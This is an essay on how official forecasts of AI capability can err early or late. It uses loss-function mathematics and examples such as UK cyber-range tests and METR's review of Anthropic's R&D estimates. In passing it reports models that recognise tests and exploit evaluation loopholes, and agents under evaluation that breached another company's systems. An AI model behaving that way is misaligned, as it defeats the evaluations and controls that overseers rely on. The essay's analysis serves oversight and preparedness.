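# The Costs of Underestimating and Overestimating AI Capability Growth

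## What counts as underestimating or overestimating AI progress

AI forecasting predicts what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Governments now commission such forecasts because they have to make decisions about testing laboratories, safety rules and defences years before the systems exist. An official forecast underestimates progress if it predicts an ability too late, which leaves regulators unprepared, and overestimates progress if it predicts one too early, which leads them to spend money and write rules for something that does not yet exist. Writers on AI policy disagree about which error is worse, and about whether an official forecaster should deliberately err in one direction.

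Suppose an office has to tell ministers when AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own, using software tools) will be able to do a week of routine software work unaided. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that the longest software tasks agents complete 80% of the time take a human professional about 30 minutes, and that this length had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. A forty-hour week is eighty times as long, or a little over six doublings. At that rate, agents would get there in about 44 months, so an office counting from January 2026 would forecast September 2029.

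That date depends on nearly every word of the question. If ministers would accept an agent that succeeds half the time, the starting length for 2025 is about 2.5 hours, and the same arithmetic gives May 2028. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, cited a doubling time of four to seven months. At four months, the stricter 80% standard gives February 2028. The date could also be later. Bengio and colleagues caution that the test tasks leave out much of what makes real work messy, such as incomplete information and coordination among several agents, so an agent that passes the test may still fail on the job. The office has to specify the task, the success rate and the meaning of "unaided" before anyone can call the estimate too early or too late.

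### Capability, deployment and effect

Capability growth is the rise over time in what AI systems can do. It is separate from how many people use the systems and how they affect jobs or security, which change on their own timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), divides AI progress into stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when the capability enters widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets or national security become measurable at scale.

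The gaps between these stages can be long. American factories saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they first adopted it, according to Sarma and colleagues, who doubt that software delivered over the internet will take as long. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs three to five more years to reach wide use, according to Bengio and colleagues. So a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Wording accounts for some of that 69-year gap, but anyone who quotes one date as the forecast for the other milestone will misstate the survey's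 results by decades.

Short-range forecasts can also be too low on one measure and too high on another. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a survey of forecasts for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance), too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care. If revenue stands in roughly for deployment and public attention for social effect, the same forecasters underestimated deployment and overestimated social effect, so it would make no sense to ask whether they underestimated "AI" as a whole.

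Even people who use a system every day can misjudge its effect. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed that AI was making them more productive on complex coding tasks, when it slowed them by 19%. The programmers overestimated AI's effect on their work, but this result does not show what the system could do by itself.

The stage that matters depends on the institution. A labour ministry can usually watch for the effect and respond as it appears. A security agency has to act earlier, because a dangerous capability may do harm while very few people have access to it. The rest of the argument concerns capability unless another stage is specified.

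### Dates, levels and the direction of the error

People underestimate AI progress when they expect a capability to arrive later than it does, or to be weaker at a given date than it turns out to be. They overestimate progress when they expect the capability to arrive earlier than it does, or to be stronger at a given date than it turns out to be. The two are easy to confuse because a forecaster who names a later year is making a lower estimate of capability.

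Predicting too late a date for a capability and predicting too low a level are normally the same error. Let C(t) be the true level of a capability at time t, and F(t) the forecast level. If both are rising and F is always below C, then F reaches any given threshold later than C does. If growth is exponential with a doubling time of d months, an estimate that is m months late is also too low by a factor of 2^(m/d). In the software example, where d is seven, an estimate fourteen months late would put the length of task that agents can manage at a quarter of its true value.

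When growth flattens, an error in the predicted level of capability can no longer be converted into an error in the predicted date. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), including one in which progress stalls. If it stalled just below a threshold, a forecaster could be almost right about the level and still predict a date for reaching the threshold when AI never does. An office would then look badly wrong if it published only dates, but fine if it published only levels.

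Even before any forecasting, an official figure for what AI can do today can also be too low or too high. Bengio and colleagues report that some models now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss what a system can do. But many models may have been trained on the questions later used to test them, which would inflate their scores.

### A bad forecast and an unlucky one

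A forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, people who specialise in forecasting AI gave a median probability of 20% that progress in the next few years would compress six years' worth of advances into two. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records on other questions, gave 8%. If the acceleration happens, it won't demonstrate that either group made a mistake, since events with a probability of 8% should happen about one time in twelve. If it doesn't happen, that will also prove little about either forecast.

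To judge forecasters, we need to see where the outcomes of many questions fell in the ranges they gave beforehand. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance*, a survey published in 2017, collected dated forecasts that can be checked this way, covering many milestones that experts expected within a decade.

According to Grey and Segerie (2025) in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters in 2021 how well the best model would score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They predicted 12.7%, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

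Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the MATH result, because the outcome lay far out in the tail of the forecasters' predictions. Their ranges were too narrow as well as too low. But two misses in one contest are weaker evidence than two independent misses would be, because the same general advance in language models raised both scores.

Forecasts in the next round were closer to the results. Grey and Segerie present the round as continued underestimation, and the forecasters in the contest did underestimate progress. But Steinhardt had also made a forecast, and neither of the 2023 results was unusual by that forecast. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile, meaning that he had placed 41% of the probability on lower values, so it was a little below his midpoint. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile.

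### Estimates, warnings and decisions

An estimate states a belief, such as a 30% chance that agents can do the week of software work by the end of 2027. A warning is a call for attention, which a forecaster issues once the probability passes some threshold. A decision commits money or staff, or changes the law. These often appear together in one document, and critics then judge one by the standard of another.

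Two offices can agree on the 30% and still disagree about the warning because they weigh the two possible mistakes differently (economists call such a weighting a loss function). Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may act differently because they weigh security against innovation differently. They add that defence planners prepare for contingencies they consider unlikely. Preparing for a war therefore doesn't mean forecasting that it will break out.

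A recent official warning shows how far a warning can differ from a forecast. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident in September, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Because the brief made no estimate, it would be unfair to count it as an overestimate if the next ten years pass without a severe loss of control.

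### Who issues official estimates

Here, an official estimate is a statement about present or future AI capability that a government or international body issues or commissions. Few sources publish such estimates regularly.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the British government's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel. The writers control the content and make no policy recommendations. They present their forecasts cautiously, as trends, expert surveys and the four OECD scenarios. These scenarios range from stagnation to systems that match people at most cognitive work, and the writers call all four plausible.

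The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 with 40 independent members, and it published its first report in July 2026. It promises an assessment free of "undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". Its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, and the panel issues shorter briefs between annual reports.

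National institutes also measure AI progress. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023 and found performance in some areas doubling every eight months, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

These bodies rely heavily on private forecasters and evaluators for their numbers, and they publish slowly relative to AI progress. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* put the length of tasks that agents complete half the time at 2.5 hours. Two months earlier, as Sarma and colleagues note, the independent evaluator METR had estimated nearly five hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. Although nobody had made a forecasting mistake, the official figure was too low by a factor of about two when it was published, or about seven months behind if task length doubles every seven months.

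### Errors in both directions

As in Steinhardt's first contest, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 with 169 people, some of them superforecasters and some specialists. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved by mid-2025. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups' AI forecasts were too low, the superforecasters' more so, and that language models scored well above expectations on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY.

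A more recent underestimate concerned FrontierMath, a collection of very hard unpublished mathematics problems. In an official document from February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited an expert forecast that gave AI an even chance of reaching 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In July 2026 the UN panel reported a leading score of 88%, already above both levels. The comparison is not exact, since the forecast concerned "undergraduate-level" problems and the panel's figure covers the benchmark's three main tiers. If the forecasters had only the easier problems in mind, though, they probably underestimated progress by even more.

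Scores can also rise steeply without anyone having misjudged them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. This growth was very fast, but people underestimated it only if they forecast a lower score at the start. Still, an office that gave ministers the first score and did not update it would have been badly out of date 16 months later.

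Overestimation has the longer history. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. By 1985 they were nowhere near it. Simon was not unusual. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' or from predictions that had already failed. More recently, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, moved a personal forecast from about 2027 to about 2030.

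The underestimates and overestimates concern different things, so counting them doesn't show which error is more common. The underestimates come mostly from the past five years and concern scores on particular tests, often over a year or two. Developers compete on those tests, and a score can rise faster than useful ability does. The overestimates tend to be long-range claims that machines will do everything people do. A forecaster could, without contradiction, expect AI to beat the next benchmark sooner than most people think and to replace all human workers much later than most people think.

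The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026 expected more impact from AI than they had nine months before. They were revising their view of AI's effects, which is weaker evidence about capability than a resolved forecast, and the revision could prove too large. In the survey for 2025, the combined forecast for benchmarks was about right, which is a reason not to assume that forecasters who were too low in 2021 will always be too low.

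## How unequal costs change the best forecast

A forecaster who is unsure when an AI capability will arrive can give a range of dates with a probability for each. A planner usually needs a single date, such as the month by which an office must hire its testing staff. The best date depends on both when the capability is likely to arrive and how bad it would be to be ready too late or too early.

### Loss functions

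A loss function assigns a cost to each possible gap between a forecast and the outcome. A forecast's expected loss is the average of these costs, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The best forecast under a given loss function is the one with the lowest expected loss.

Suppose a capability is equally likely to arrive in 12, 24 or 84 months. Under absolute error, the cost is the number of months between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 24 months misses by 12, 0 or 60 months, an average of 24. A forecast of 40 months misses by 28, 16 or 44, an average of about 29, so 24 is the better forecast. Squared error multiplies each miss by itself, so large misses count for much more. The average squared error is 1,248 for a forecast of 24 months and 992 for a forecast of 40, so 40 is the better forecast under squared error.

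The best forecast under absolute error is 24, the median, and the best under squared error is 40, the mean. The same holds for other distributions. Let T be the arrival time and d the forecast. The expected squared error is E[(T − d)²], and its slope as d changes is 2(d − E[T]), which is zero only when d equals the mean. For absolute error, moving the forecast one month later brings it a month closer to every later outcome and takes it a month further from every earlier one. This reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies later, so the best forecast is the median.

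Both of these loss functions treat a month too late and a month too early as equally bad. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, Granger (2001, first published in 1969) pointed out that real costs in economics and management are often asymmetric, and proposed adding a constant to the usual forecast to allow for this. Under fairly general conditions, the constant can be zero if the costs are symmetric.

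### Deriving the quantile rule

Say that each month of being ready too late costs 4 units and each month of being ready too early costs 1. Being late means that the capability arrived before the office expected it, so lateness is the cost of underestimation. Let F(d) be the probability that the capability has arrived by month d, and f(t) the probability density at month t. The expected cost of planning to be ready at month d is

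C(d) = 4 × ∫₀ᵈ (d − t) f(t) dt + 1 × ∫ᵈ^∞ (t − d) f(t) dt

The first integral is the expected number of months late, and the second is the expected number of months early. To find the cheapest date, ask what happens if the office postpones readiness by one short step. If the capability has already arrived, which has probability F(d), the delay adds 4 units per month. If it hasn't, which has probability 1 − F(d), the delay saves 1 unit per month. The slope of the cost curve is therefore

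C′(d) = 4F(d) − [1 − F(d)] = 5F(d) − 1

Postponing the date d lowers the expected cost when F(d), the probability of arrival by d, is below one fifth, and raises it when F(d) is above one fifth. The expected cost is therefore lowest when F(d) = 1/5, which makes d the 20th percentile of the arrival time.

With any other pair of linear costs, the office should be ready on the date d at which F(d) equals the cost of being a month early divided by the sum of the two monthly costs. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) derive the same rule in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* and note that it doesn't require a bell-shaped distribution. The office can read the date off the cumulative probability curve. Shopkeepers use the same rule to decide how much perishable stock to order, and a similar rule sets the probability at which a warning is worth issuing.

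### A worked example

In this example, the arrival time is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The arrival time therefore can't be negative, and the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The median is 36 months and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.6, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 20 and 66 months.

The 20th percentile of a standard bell curve lies 0.84 standard deviations below its middle. The best readiness date is therefore 36 × exp(−0.84 × 0.6), or about 22 months. Other cost ratios give quite different dates:

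| Cost of a month late : cost of a month early | Chance that the capability arrives first | Best readiness date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 10% | about 17 months |
| 4 : 1 | 20% | about 22 months |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 36 months |
| 1 : 4 | 80% | about 60 months |

At a cost ratio of 4 to 1, planning for month 22 has an expected cost of 27 units, compared with 38 for planning for the median and 51 for planning for the mean of 43 months. Most of the 27 units come from being early. The office will be ready early in four cases out of five, often by years, and it accepts this because being late costs so much more.

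A rough estimate of the ratio captures most of the benefit, provided the probabilities are right. If being late costs nine times as much as being early but the office assumes four times, its plan for month 22 will cost about 8% more than the best plan. If the office ignores the asymmetry and plans for month 36, that plan will cost more than twice as much as the best one.

The office that plans for month 22 still thinks the capability is equally likely to arrive before or after month 36, so publishing "22 months" as its estimate of the arrival date would mislead readers.

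### When large errors cost disproportionately more

If costs are linear, each additional month of delay does the same damage. For a security agency, later months may do more damage if attackers learn to exploit a capability while the defences are missing. One alternative is to square the errors and then weight overestimates and underestimates differently. The best forecast is then an expectile, which generalises the mean as a quantile generalises the median.

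In the 36-month example, suppose the cost is four times the squared delay in months if the office is late, and the squared wait in months if it is early. The expected cost is then lowest when the expected number of months early is four times the expected number of months late. This moves the best date from 22 months to about 31, with a 40% chance that the office is late.

Squaring the errors leads the office to get ready later, even though it penalizes long delays more heavily. It also penalizes long waits more heavily, and this distribution allows much longer waits than delays. An office that is ready at month 22 can't be more than 22 months late, but it could easily wait five years or more for the capability to arrive. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, a 2025 paper, makes the related point that squared error is highly sensitive to extreme outcomes and quantile loss much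 less so. Two offices could agree that being late is four times as bad as being early and still choose dates nine months apart if only one of them squares its errors.

The linex loss function avoids this by treating the two sides differently. The economist Hal Varian introduced it in the 1970s for assessing property values. If e is the outcome minus the forecast, the loss is

L(e) = exp(ae) − ae − 1

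When a is positive, the loss grows almost exponentially as the outcome rises above the forecast and almost linearly as the outcome falls below it. When a is negative, the reverse is true. When a is close to zero, the curve has nearly the same shape as squared error.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the best forecast has a simple formula. The expected value of exp(a(Y − d)), where Y is the outcome and d the forecast, is exp(a(μ − d) + a²σ²/2). The expected loss is therefore

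exp(a(μ − d) + a²σ²/2) − a(μ − d) − 1

Its slope with respect to d is zero only when the exponential equals 1, which requires a(μ − d) + a²σ²/2 = 0. Solving for d gives

d = μ + aσ²/2

The sign of *a* is easy to get wrong. If the forecast is a level of capability, an office that fears underestimation needs a positive *a*, which raises the forecast. If the forecast is an arrival date, the same office needs a negative *a*, which makes the date earlier. *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* (Zellner, 1986) defines the error as forecast minus outcome, so its formula has a minus sign.

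With a = −0.1 and the date measured in months, being ready a year late costs about twice as much as being ready a year early, and being ready three years late costs about twelve times as much as being ready three years early. If the arrival date is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 months, the best forecast is 1.8 months before the mean. With a standard deviation of 12 months, it is 7.2 months before. Doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the shift, whereas under the 4-to-1 linear costs it would only double the shift, from about 5 months to 10.

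A fixed safety margin is therefore a poor substitute for the calculation. Granger described a constant shift as useful but not optimal. Christoffersen and Diebold show that when uncertainty varies over time, a margin that is right on average is too large when uncertainty is low, and can be worse than no margin if uncertainty is low enough. For example, an office that always moved its forecast dates for AI capabilities forward by a year would shift the date too far for a capability that was plainly only months away.

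### Deliberate bias and bias correction

Forecasters deliberately bias a forecast when they shift it away from their best estimate because one error does more harm than the other. This differs from bias correction, which removes a known systematic error to make the forecast more accurate.

Call-centre managers can have reason to bias their forecasts deliberately. A manager who forecasts too many calls pays for idle staff, while one who forecasts too few keeps customers waiting. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (Bastianin, Galeotti and Manera, 2018) compares ways of combining the forecasts of several statistical models. One is to take the highest forecast, which the paper associates with a manager who is averse to understaffing. Such a manager can use the highest forecast without believing it is the most accurate.

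Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, corrects for bias in a mathematical model of AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence in January 2026 was a year and a half earlier than the model's. The model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy, both of which Lifland thought would speed up progress. But Lifland put an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, about a year and a half later than the model did, which someone who merely wanted to err on the early side would not have done.

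These adjustments should affect a forecaster's record differently. A successful correction brings the average error closer to zero. Deliberate bias at a 4 to 1 ratio should make the forecast date come before the event about 80% of the time, which a critic who expected unbiased forecasts would call a failure.

If a forecaster adjusts a forecast for unequal costs without saying so, a planner may adjust it again. Suppose the forecaster in the 36-month example reports 22 months, which already allows for the 4-to-1 costs. A planner who takes this for the median and applies the same allowance gets about 13 months. The chance that the capability arrives by then is under 5%, so the planner is acting as though being late cost about twenty times as much as being early, instead of four times.

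A deliberate bias is hard to detect afterwards. Zellner discusses a study in which almost all economic forecasters had underestimated inflation and most had overestimated growth. The forecasters may have been irrational or may have shifted their forecasts on purpose, or the period may have been unusual. As Zellner says, past errors alone aren't enough to determine which. The paper shows how to estimate the linex parameter *a* from a run of errors, but only by assuming that the forecaster used linex loss.

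In *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019) explain that many different loss functions have the same best forecast, so researchers cannot tell from forecasts and outcomes which one a forecaster used. Under some assumptions, they can still infer which quantity the forecaster was reporting, such as a 30th percentile. The method needs a long series of similar forecasts, like the Federal Reserve's quarterly forecasts of growth, and AI forecasters don't yet have one.

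### What a forecaster has to be told

If the best forecast depends on the loss function, a request for "your best forecast" is incomplete. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) argues that nobody can meaningfully judge a single-number forecast unless the forecaster knew in advance either the loss function or the quantity to report, such as the mean or the 20th percentile. If the forecaster knew only the quantity, the judge must choose a loss function under which the forecaster expects the lowest loss by reporting that quantity truthfully.

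In a simulation in the same paper, the best of three forecasters depends on how error is measured. Each predicts the price of a volatile asset 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and always reports the true mean, while the "optimist" always predicts 5 and the "pessimist" always predicts 0.05. The statistician wins easily on squared error, but the pessimist wins narrowly on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The optimist wins when the error is divided by the forecast.

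The statistician knew far more than the other forecasters but lost because nobody had said which number to report. The price distribution was lopsided, with a median less than half its mean, so the mean was a poor forecast in a contest scored by absolute error. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster, who has the statistician's knowledge and also knows the loss function. This forecaster matches the statistician on squared error and beats everyone on the other measures.

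AI forecasts have already caused this kind of confusion. The AI Futures Project complains that newspapers compared 2027, the single most likely year in its 2025 forecasts, with medians from its later work. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, did move to a later date, but his median moved by about two and a half years, less than a comparison with 2027 suggests. In the 36-month example, the most likely date is about 25 months away, the median is 36 and the mean is 43. A reporter who compared the most likely date with the mean would find a delay of a year and a half, even though the forecast had not changed.

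A scoring rule can also bias forecasts without anyone intending it. Gneiting found that businesses often score forecasts by percentage error, the size of the miss divided by the outcome, and warned that this measure favours forecasts that are much too low. In the 36-month example, this measure makes 25 months the best forecast. A ministry that graded its forecasters this way would get dates eleven months before the median, even if it had never considered whether being late was worse than being early.

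Some quantities can't be scored properly on their own. An official worried about extreme cases might ask for the average outcome across the worst 5%, which financial firms call conditional value-at-risk. Gneiting proves that no loss function makes reporting that average truthfully the best strategy for every distribution. A percentile can be scored properly on its own, so an office that wants to check its forecasters later should ask for one instead.

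Gneiting's rule remains the usual starting point, and *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) builds on it. But naming the quantity doesn't always settle which of two forecasters did better. For example, infinitely many loss functions suit the 20th percentile. Yen and Yen (2018), in *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles*, explain that these can rank the same two forecasts differently when the forecasters' models are wrong or when each has information that the other lacks. Both conditions are likely in AI forecasting. An office that wants a definite ranking should announce the exact loss function beforehand.

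### Unbounded losses and unknown tails

The calculation works only if the expected loss is finite. If large errors are harmful enough and likely enough, the expected loss is infinite. Suppose an office forecasts the length of task, in hours, that AI agents will be able to do, and its uncertainty about this length is lognormal. Suppose also that the harm from underestimation grows exponentially with the size of the error in hours, as in linex loss with a positive a. The harm then grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so every finite forecast has an infinite expected loss. The calculation therefore can't be used to choose between a forecast of one hour and a forecast of a hundred.

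The formula μ + aσ²/2 gives a finite answer because it applies to the normal distribution, whose tails are thin enough. Where there is no finite answer, the office could get one by measuring capability in doublings instead of hours, or by capping the loss. Either may be sensible, since no real harm grows forever. With a cap, though, the forecast may depend heavily on its level, and the office may have little evidence for choosing it.

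A capability might never arrive. Any chance of that, however small, makes the mean arrival time infinite, so squared error has no best forecast. Quantiles below the total probability of arrival are still finite. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the capability in the 36-month example never arrives, and that the original distribution describes the other 75%. The 20th percentile moves only from 22 months to 25. But an office for which being early is four times as costly as being late would need the 80th percentile. The probability of arrival never exceeds 75%, so that percentile doesn't exist, and the office's loss function implies that it should never get ready.

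The accuracy of a quantile depends on how well the forecaster has estimated that part of the distribution. If the log standard deviation in the example is 0.9 instead of 0.6, the median is still 36 months, but the 20th percentile falls from 22 months to 17. The choice of standard deviation matters more when costs are more lopsided. At 99 to 1, the office needs the 1st percentile, which is about nine months with a standard deviation of 0.6 and about four with 0.9.

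A forecaster's track record can show whether their 20th percentiles are roughly right, because about four out of twenty such dates should turn out to be too late. Out of twenty 1st percentiles, probably none will be too late, but the same is true if the dates are really 3rd percentiles. So when being late is far worse than being early, the best date depends on probabilities that almost no one can check.

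## What underestimation costs

The 4-to-1 example assumed that each month of delay does the same damage. In practice, the damage depends on what an office still has to do when the capability arrives. An underestimate can leave a regulator without the staff, powers or tests it needs. It also loses the time an earlier warning would have given, and it can let weak institutions become established before anyone notices their weakness.

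### Regulators without staff, powers or tests

A finance ministry that expects a capability in six years has little reason to fund a regulator's testing staff this year. If the capability arrives in two years, the regulator can't catch up quickly, because it usually needs a law before it can demand information from companies, and it needs specialists before it can build tests or interpret the information. Until it has both, it relies on what developers choose to publish.

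What developers publish can be too reassuring. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says that in August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The evaluator METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

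METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times.

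Anthropic's private estimate was hardly an underestimate. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and the company thought its central figure was more likely too high than too low. But the public version stated flatly that the factor was below two, when Anthropic could not rule out that it was higher. The mistake was mostly in the wording, though a regulator who relied on that wording would have been as badly informed as by a low estimate.

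The correction took about twelve weeks, and METR could make it only because Anthropic shared unpublished data. A regulator without that access still can't check the correction fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had raised a related objection to Anthropic's February report, saying that the company's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely.

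An error about the rate of progress matters more the further ahead an office looks. If progress is twice as fast as the office assumes, a capability it expects in one year will arrive in six months, and one it expects in four years will arrive in two. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks at one company, so it doesn't justify halving every official date. But if an office still used the 2024 rate for those tasks, anything it expected in four years would arrive about two years sooner than planned.

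### The arithmetic of warning time

Warning time is the interval between a credible warning and the arrival of the capability. Let W be the warning time, P the time that preparation takes, and R the time that officials take to begin. When the capability arrives, the office will still need

U = R + P − W

months to get ready. If U is zero or negative, the office is ready in time. If it is positive, the capability exists for U months while the office is still preparing, and harm becomes possible.

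Suppose officials need one month to approve a new test and specialists then need five months to build it. With nine months' warning, they finish three months early, but with four, they finish two months late.

An underestimate reduces W, but the first few months of error may do no harm. The office with three months to spare can receive its warning two months late and still be ready. If the warning comes five months late, the office is unprepared for two months. The harm therefore starts only after the spare months run out, and it grows from there, whereas the 4-to-1 rule penalized every month of lateness, including the first.

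Slow preparations have less room for error. Suppose an accurate forecast would give 20 months' warning, but an underestimate delays the warning by six months, leaving 14. An office that needs five months to build a test still has plenty of time, but one that needs 18 months to set up an inspection system will finish four months late.

### The cyber tests of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute measures hacking ability by having AI agents attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's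 multi-step attack simulations.

The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and that GPT-6.2 Astra, which the institute tested from 10 to 13 November, solved it in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

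The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the estimating error, writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also describes the institute as caught off guard by the speed of progress.

But the institute had started early enough. In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached "Critical" cyber capability, a level at which a model could, for example, devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. If the institute had waited for that announcement to begin its five months of work, Zero Energy would not have been ready until January 2027. Zero Energy was ready in time for the models, but it was too easy for them because the institute had underestimated how capable they would be.

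That error mainly left the institute with less information. When one model never solves a range and the next always solves it, the institute can tell that ability jumped but not by how much. It needs a harder range to find out what GPT-6.2 Astra cannot do, and if that range also takes five months to build, it won't be ready until spring 2027.

The success rate is weaker evidence about real attacks than it seems, because the institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute has no power to stop a company from releasing a model, so ministers would have learned more from a harder test but gained no new way to respond.

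### How long slower preparations take

In July 2026, Illinois became the third US state to enact a law on the most advanced AI models and the first to require independent safety audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets the size threshold, whichever is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

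The state Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0 five days later, on 27 May, according to anintent.pages.dev, which cites NBC News. The governor signed it within six weeks. Legislators could work from laws in California and New York, so the process was probably faster than it would be for a state starting from nothing. The longest wait is the nearly 18 months between the signature and the first audits.

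In tests, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest range seven months after the first success on a small one. The Illinois audits will begin more than 13 months after those tests. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the audits will check whether developers follow their own safety standards. They won't measure hacking ability, so the comparison is rough. The state will have some oversight before the audits begin, because developers will have to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents from January 2027.

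The 2028 date also does not prove that Illinois legislators underestimated AI. The law has detailed requirements for auditors' competence and independence, and firms may need time to hire and train people to meet them. A legislator who expected very fast progress might still have chosen that date.

One way to judge whether such timetables are too slow is to compare them with the lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This lag is roughly how long attackers must wait to use a leading company's new capability without the company's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models now trail closed models in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The table uses the lag as the warning time and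 assumes that work starts on the day of the warning, so R is zero.

| Preparation | Time taken | Unprepared after 4 months' warning | Unprepared after 7 months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing institute builds a new cyber range | 5 months | 1 month | none |
| A signed Illinois law takes effect | 6 months | 2 months | none |
| A new UN panel publishes its first report | about 10 months | 6 months | 3 months |
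| Illinois audits begin after the signature | about 18 months | 14 months | 11 months |

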